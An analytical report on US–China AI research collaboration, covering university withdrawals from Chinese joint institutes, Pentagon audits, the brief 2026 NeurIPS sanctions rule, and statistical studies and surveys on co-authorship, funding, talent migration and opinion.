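Universities have ended far more collaborations than prosecutors have. MIT had to decide early whether to restrict collaboration, because Chinese AI companies were paying for research on its campus. SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, joined MIT in an AI alliance in February 2018, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, signed a five-year agreement with MIT's computer science laboratory that June. In April 2019 MIT stopped accepting new work from the telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. It also began an extra review of projects linked to China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, which considered human rights among other criteria.

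That October the Commerce Department put SenseTime and iFlytek on its Entity List over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. MIT said it would review its relationship with SenseTime, and in February 2020 it ended the iFlytek sponsorship agreement more than three years early. MIT made that decision through its own procedure, and no law required it.

Georgia Tech took much longer to act. In December 2016 it agreed with Tianjin University and the city of Shenzhen to set up a joint institute in Shenzhen, and in December 2020 the Commerce Department added Tianjin University to the Entity List. Georgia Tech responded by dropping a planned PhD programme and capping enrolment at 10% of what it had intended, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, but it kept the institute open. In May 2024 the House Select Committee on China began asking questions, including why Georgia Tech did not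 appear to have reported at least $250 million that Shenzhen had allocated to build the campus.

Georgia Tech announced its withdrawal in September 2024, saying the listing had made the partnership "no longer tenable" given the university's extensive role in national security, WSB-TV reported. The listing was almost four years old by then, so the committee's inquiry better explains the timing. Nearly 300 students were enrolled. The work with Tianjin had led to what the university called the first functional semiconductor made from graphene, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Tech to end partnership with Chinese university over security concerns*. That result shows both what joint research can produce and what the committee feared China would gain from it.

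Berkeley began withdrawing the same year from the Shenzhen institute it owned jointly with Tsinghua, also after the committee had raised concerns, including about money from the Shenzhen government. Berkeley told the committee that its own faculty had done only open research there, but that it could not see what researchers from other institutions were doing. This reason is more specific than Georgia Tech's. By withdrawing, Berkeley gave up a shared base for research and graduate teaching in data science and other fields.

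The University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong in January 2025, after nearly two decades. In October 2024 federal prosecutors had charged five Chinese graduates of the programme with offences that included lying to investigators about a night-time visit to a military training site in Michigan. Rep. John Moolenaar's office called the institute a hub for Chinese talent development and listed Chinese state recruitment programmes that operated there. The university's president cited national security. The closure ended a route to a Michigan degree for engineering students in Shanghai and left Americans with one fewer place to study in China.

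None of the three universities said it had found stolen technology. They were responding to a government listing, criminal charges against former students or pressure from Congress, any of which can justify leaving a partnership with modest benefits. The closures are much better evidence of Washington's influence over universities than of China's gains from the institutes.

The results of the Pentagon's August 2026 audits should be read with the same care. On October 19 the department announced more than 80 "termination-related" actions at the 30 universities. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said the department had gone "30-for-30". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the 80 terminated programmes as "propaganda cells" that existed to steal intellectual property.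 But Custer (2026), in *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success*, notes that the Washington Post read the replies of 17 universities and found that many had already planned to end the programmes or said that no sensitive technology was involved. Six intended to keep at least some of their Chinese ties.

Virginia Tech was one of seven universities that the Pentagon praised for going "above and beyond". According to IANS's *US university fast-tracks closure of joint programme with Chinese institution* (2026), it had decided in 2025 to wind down its undergraduate programme with Xidian University and had already stopped admitting students, though those enrolled could have continued until 2029. After the audit, the university chose to close the programme at the end of this academic year, so the Pentagon gained an earlier closing date for a programme that was already ending.

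### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In March 2026 a US sanctions rule briefly threatened a much larger meeting place for AI researchers, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A foundation in California runs NeurIPS, which is one of the field's leading conferences. The Wire China reports that China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and that Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

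On March 23 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that required submissions to comply with US sanctions. It linked to a Treasury search tool covering many more organisations than US law required the conference to exclude, including Chinese AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. Previously NeurIPS had barred only those on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which officials often use against drug traffickers and militants, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. According to Caixin Global (2026), the Treasury said in 2004 that standard peer review and copyediting were permissible, though substantial rewriting or co-authorship with a sanctioned party might not be.

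Chinese organisations reacted within days. On March 25 the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, issued its *Statement* (2026). CAST stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would no longer count papers accepted there in 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its own projects.

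Later the same day NeurIPS withdrew the rule, which had lasted four days. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, apologised and said that it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. Weeks later, as authors prepared their papers for the May deadline, CAST was still refusing to count them. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home.

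The episode shows how easily a cautious institution can restrict more than the law requires, though it should not be read as a deliberate American attempt to exclude Chinese science. Universities fear that the new grant conditions will also lead to excessive restrictions. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, says American colleagues now worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

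### What Chinese officials and scholars say, and what Beijing restricts

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the Pentagon's longer list in July 2026 by accusing Washington of having "continuously overstretched the concept of national security", and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions. *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, cites the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who said the list now includes universities outside the traditional defence sector.

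After the audits, the same newspaper published Li's (2026) commentary, *US' academic McCarthyism self-harming*. Li accepts that any government may protect sensitive military technology, but objects to treating a scientist's institution as evidence of wrongdoing and says that Washington should examine individual projects. This is close to the case-by-case review that JASON recommended. Li does not discuss military-civil fusion, the main reason American officials give for looking at the institution.

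Others in China have concluded that they should depend less on American venues. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of this year's NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". National scientific bodies have asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

Beijing also limits what its own researchers can share. Rules from 2018 require Chinese scientists to submit data from state-funded projects to official management before they publish abroad, and the Data Security Law of 2021 controls the export of data the state considers important. In 2023 the country's main academic database cut off many foreign users from theses and conference proceedings. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to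 the United States. Even if a US university keeps all its Chinese partnerships, its partners may therefore be unable to send data or travel.

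## Evidence from statistical studies and surveys: collaboration, talent and public opinion

Statistical studies use the papers, grants and CVs of many thousands of scientists to measure how research changed as the US government began treating collaboration with China as a security risk. They cover far more people and campuses than the court cases and institute closures do. But they can't detect stolen secrets, and in almost all of them the data end before the funding bans of 2026.

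### Is collaboration falling?

Whether US-Chinese collaboration on AI has grown depends on whether joint papers are measured as a share of US or Chinese papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers nearly 500,000 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. US papers became more likely over time to have a Chinese co-author, but since 2017 Chinese papers have become slightly less likely to have an American one. Both can be true if China's total output grows faster than the number of joint papers.

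*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that joint US–Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The paper also reports that the international share of machine-learning papers fell from 2020 to 2024, and links this to a drop in US–Chinese collaboration.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used almost two million AI papers to estimate how many each pair of countries would write together if they chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. The number of US–Chinese papers rose between 2000 and 2021 but fell increasingly short of this estimate. The gap was already widening in the 2000s, so US policy after 2018 can't have started it. Over the same period, Britain and Germany moved closer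 to the US and away from China, while France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved closer to both.

The sharpest decline appears in research that governments consider strategic. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which also runs the tracker of Chinese defence universities, examined more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies. According to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, US–Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019. US scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and are now involved in slightly more than a quarter, though the US is still China's largest partner. ASPI attributes the decline to government policy, mainly because it coincided with the China Initiative. The timing is weak evidence by itself, since the pandemic began soon afterwards.

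### Why Wagner doubts that policy is the main cause

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, argues that much of the apparent decline in China's international collaboration reflects faster growth in its purely domestic papers. The share of China's papers with a foreign co-author fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields she could analyse, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering, 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. But the number of such papers rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025, while purely domestic papers rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million.

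Wagner also notes that collaboration held up best in computer science, engineering and materials science, and fell furthest in psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security rules were driving the decline, it should be steepest in fields where research has military uses. She concludes that scientists kept their most valuable partnerships despite the extra trouble and let weaker ones lapse.

Wagner makes a good case that policy was not the main cause of the overall decline, but her evidence is much less informative about work with Americans, because her figures combine all of China's foreign partners. A Chinese engineer who replaced a co-author in Texas with one in Pakistan would leave the international share unchanged, and ASPI finds that China has built up its ties with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Fields that started with a high international share also had further to fall. Wagner herself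 says that her data cannot separate the effects of policy from those of China's growth, and that they do not capture partnerships that fear prevented from starting.

Another of her findings is less certain. In samples of computer science papers from before and after 2018, "facial recognition" disappeared from the titles and abstracts of papers with Chinese authors, and "jamming" became rarer even though its use rose worldwide. She suggests that researchers were describing their work in less sensitive terms. But "drone" and "adversarial" rose faster in the Chinese papers than elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with a general effort to avoid military-sounding words. She calls the analysis preliminary.

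### Comparing exposed and unexposed scientists

Four studies each estimate the effect of US–Chinese tensions by comparing changes in outcomes for people exposed to the tensions with changes for similar people who were less exposed. This method assumes that, without the tensions, outcomes in both groups would have followed the same trend.

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) followed researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined grants and changes of research topic. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues,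 2024) used online CVs and publication records to study students and scientists with Chinese names.

| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Estimated effect on the exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 researchers in China who relied on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations; about 9% fewer papers in top journals |
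| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries | 2.1% fewer biomedical papers; 10.1% fewer citations to them |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding a year |
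| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and US-based scientists | Varies by outcome | 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme; 4% less likely to stay after graduating; scientists 8–11% less productive |

The first study offers some support for restrictions. Researchers in China replaced the American co-authors they lost, but the new co-authors had weaker publication records. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the lost collaborations China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This estimate is much less certain than the 6% and 9%, because it extends results from a selected group to the whole country. The sample leaves out researchers who depended on both American and European partners, and those researchers were stronger on average. The study also treats all the US restrictions of 2018 as a single event, so it can't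 isolate the effect of the prosecutions.

Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found little or no decline among researchers in China. A difference in who was studied helps reconcile the two results. Flynn's group studied Chinese scientists who had relied on American research, which they could still read, whereas Aghion's group studied those who had written papers with Americans. Losing a collaborator seems to do more damage than political tension does to someone who only reads the work. This fits the argument of congressional staff that collaboration passes on unpublished know-how, although the citation figures don't show that the know-how was sensitive.

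On the American side, Jia and colleagues found a loss of similar size per scientist. They can't say whether the affected scientists did weaker work or whether others became reluctant to cite them. The exposed group had also been far more productive to begin with, averaging 5.9 biomedical papers a year against 3.0 for the comparison group, so the two may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed. China's closed borders during Covid would also have hurt scientists with Chinese partners most, but the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and leaving out papers about Covid made no difference.

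Their interviews with 12 scientists help explain the numbers. Some had lost access to students, laboratories and equipment in China. Others thought they could legally continue a collaboration but feared that any reporting mistake would bring an investigation, so they felt they had to choose between Chinese colleagues and American grants.

NIH has reportedly gone further since then by flagging progress reports that list papers with foreign co-authors, and some grantees say the agency asked them to remove such papers (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*). If scientists stop reporting joint work, researchers will find it harder to distinguish a real decline in collaboration from a drop in reporting.

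Scientists also respond by changing what they study. Li and colleagues measured this by how much the mix of journals a scientist cited had changed. The exposed group moved further from their old topics, and those who moved lost less funding. But changing topic gave no clear protection to scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in high-risk fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, it was associated with even larger losses. By the end of 2021, 8% of the exposed group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The study doesn't show whether scientists won less federal money because they applied less often or because reviewers turned them down more often. Clearer rules might help if fear kept scientists from applying, but would do little about biased reviewers.

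### Policy or hostility?

These estimates measure the effects of a whole period, in which much more changed than the rules. Flynn and colleagues date the start of the tensions to 2016, when China became a target in the presidential campaign, and find that many of the effects began then, two years before the China Initiative. The effects extended to people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese given names, who are probably American, and to ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Applications and enrolments from China fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. This suggests that many people were reacting to perceived hostility rather than to a rule that applied to them.

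That makes the harm from a narrow restriction hard to predict. If officials banned work with only a few weapons laboratories, explained the ban carefully and applied it to everyone, it might do much less harm than these estimates imply. A longer list accompanied by talk of spies and "propaganda cells" could drive away people whose research it did not cover.

None of the four studies reports a separate estimate for AI. The one on NIH covers only life scientists, and the others cover science and engineering broadly. AI researchers can often move to a private company, so losing a federal grant or a foreign co-author may affect them differently.

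### Are joint AI papers better?

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, tried to measure what collaboration adds to AI research. They used a database of 5.4 million AI papers to match joint papers with others that had the same publication year, team size and institution for the last author, who usually leads the laboratory. They then compared citations in the first two years after publication.

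Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than the papers they were matched with throughout the period from 2005 to 2018. American-led papers gained from Chinese co-authors only in the last four years of that period, when the benefit was about the same for both countries.

Part of the gain may come from selection. Working across a 12-hour time difference is tiresome, so teams may persist only with their best ideas. AlShebli and colleagues tested this by looking at Canada and South Korea, which face a similar time difference, and found no comparable gain. That counts against the time-zone explanation, but there could still be selection by ability, since abler scientists are probably more likely than colleagues at the same university to attract good partners abroad. Joint papers also reach readers in the world's two largest AI communities, which could raise their citations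 even if the research were no better. The finding makes it unlikely that Americans were getting nothing out of these partnerships by 2018, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose today.

The same study shows that joint work depends heavily on migration. AI scientists who had moved from China to the US were nearly 30 times as likely to collaborate with colleagues in China as similar scientists in the US who had not. A policy that changes which scientists move to the US will therefore also affect collaboration, even if it doesn't address joint papers.

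### Who wants to leave, and who does

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the best-known survey of Chinese-origin scientists, surveyed 1,304 researchers at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the US. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, and most of this group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

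The survey did not use a random sample. Xie and colleagues ran it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which was formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and frightened or angry scientists had more reason to reply. The researchers warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. The timing also matters because the survey began while the China Initiative was running and ended weeks after the Justice Department closed it.

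Scientists who think about leaving don't necessarily leave. In the same paper, publication records show more Chinese-origin scientists returning to China each year, but the rise began long before 2018. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. The total returning was still very small compared with the number who stayed.

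The newest figures on leading AI researchers seem to conflict. In the Carnegie Endowment analysis *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited an earlier study's list of top Chinese researchers. Of the 100 who had been at US institutions, the vast majority still worked at one, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) instead traced contributors to research at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Most of the 80 with some US affiliation, who were the most cited researchers in the group, also ended up there.

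Each study's result depends heavily on whom it sampled. Carnegie sampled people who had already built careers in the US, while Johnston and Zegart sampled people who had contributed to a Chinese company's work. Together, the studies suggest that most researchers established in the US stay there, but that China can still build a first-rate laboratory with those who return or never leave.

The supply of new researchers has shifted more clearly. In a sample of papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about half the authors had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, and fewer Chinese graduates were going abroad for further study. American hostility is only one possible reason. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes Matt Sheehan of Carnegie as saying that there were "lots of opportunities" to do the best AI research in China in 2025, whereas five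 or ten years earlier it required moving to America.

The second Trump administration has sent Chinese students conflicting messages. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", a phrase he did not define. In August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Flynn and colleagues' results suggest that the first announcement could deter applicants even if officials revoked few visas. Chinese enrolment in US doctoral programmes fell after 2016, although earlier research had found no increase in student visa refusals that would explain the decline.

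### How opinion changes with the question

People in US policy and science are wary of research collaboration with China, but few want to reject joint projects outright. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, surveyed 1,249 members of the US policy community (officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars) and 7,154 scientists working in the US. Each respondent read about an NSF proposal that had passed peer review, was unclassified and was not subject to export controls. The researchers randomly varied the field and whether the foreign partner was based in Germany or China, then asked whether to fund the project unconditionally, fund it with extra safeguards or reject it.

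Among the policy group, support for unconditional funding was 68.2% when the partner was in Germany and 27.6% when the partner was in China. Among scientists, the figures were 47.5% and 29.7%. Scientists of Asian descent showed the same gap, which makes ethnic prejudice a less likely explanation. The gap was similar for batteries, biotechnology and robotics, and only slightly smaller for environmental science, so respondents were reacting more to the country than to the sensitivity of the work.

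Only 12.6% of the policy group and 4.5% of scientists rejected the Chinese project. Most chose to fund it with conditions, such as screening for military affiliations or a ban on surveillance uses, which is close to case-by-case review. A question that offered only "fund" or "reject" would have hidden this conditional support. The result does not show that respondents would oppose a list-based ban, because the proposal did not say whether the Chinese partner belonged to a listed institution. Germany is an unusually trusted partner, so a comparison with India or Brazil might have produced a smaller gap.

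Polls of the general public show much more negative attitudes toward China. Flynn and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with a negative view of China rose from around 55% in 2015 to 81% in 2024. But these surveys measure opinion of China as a country, and someone who dislikes the Chinese government may still want an American university to admit a Chinese doctoral student or finish a joint paper.
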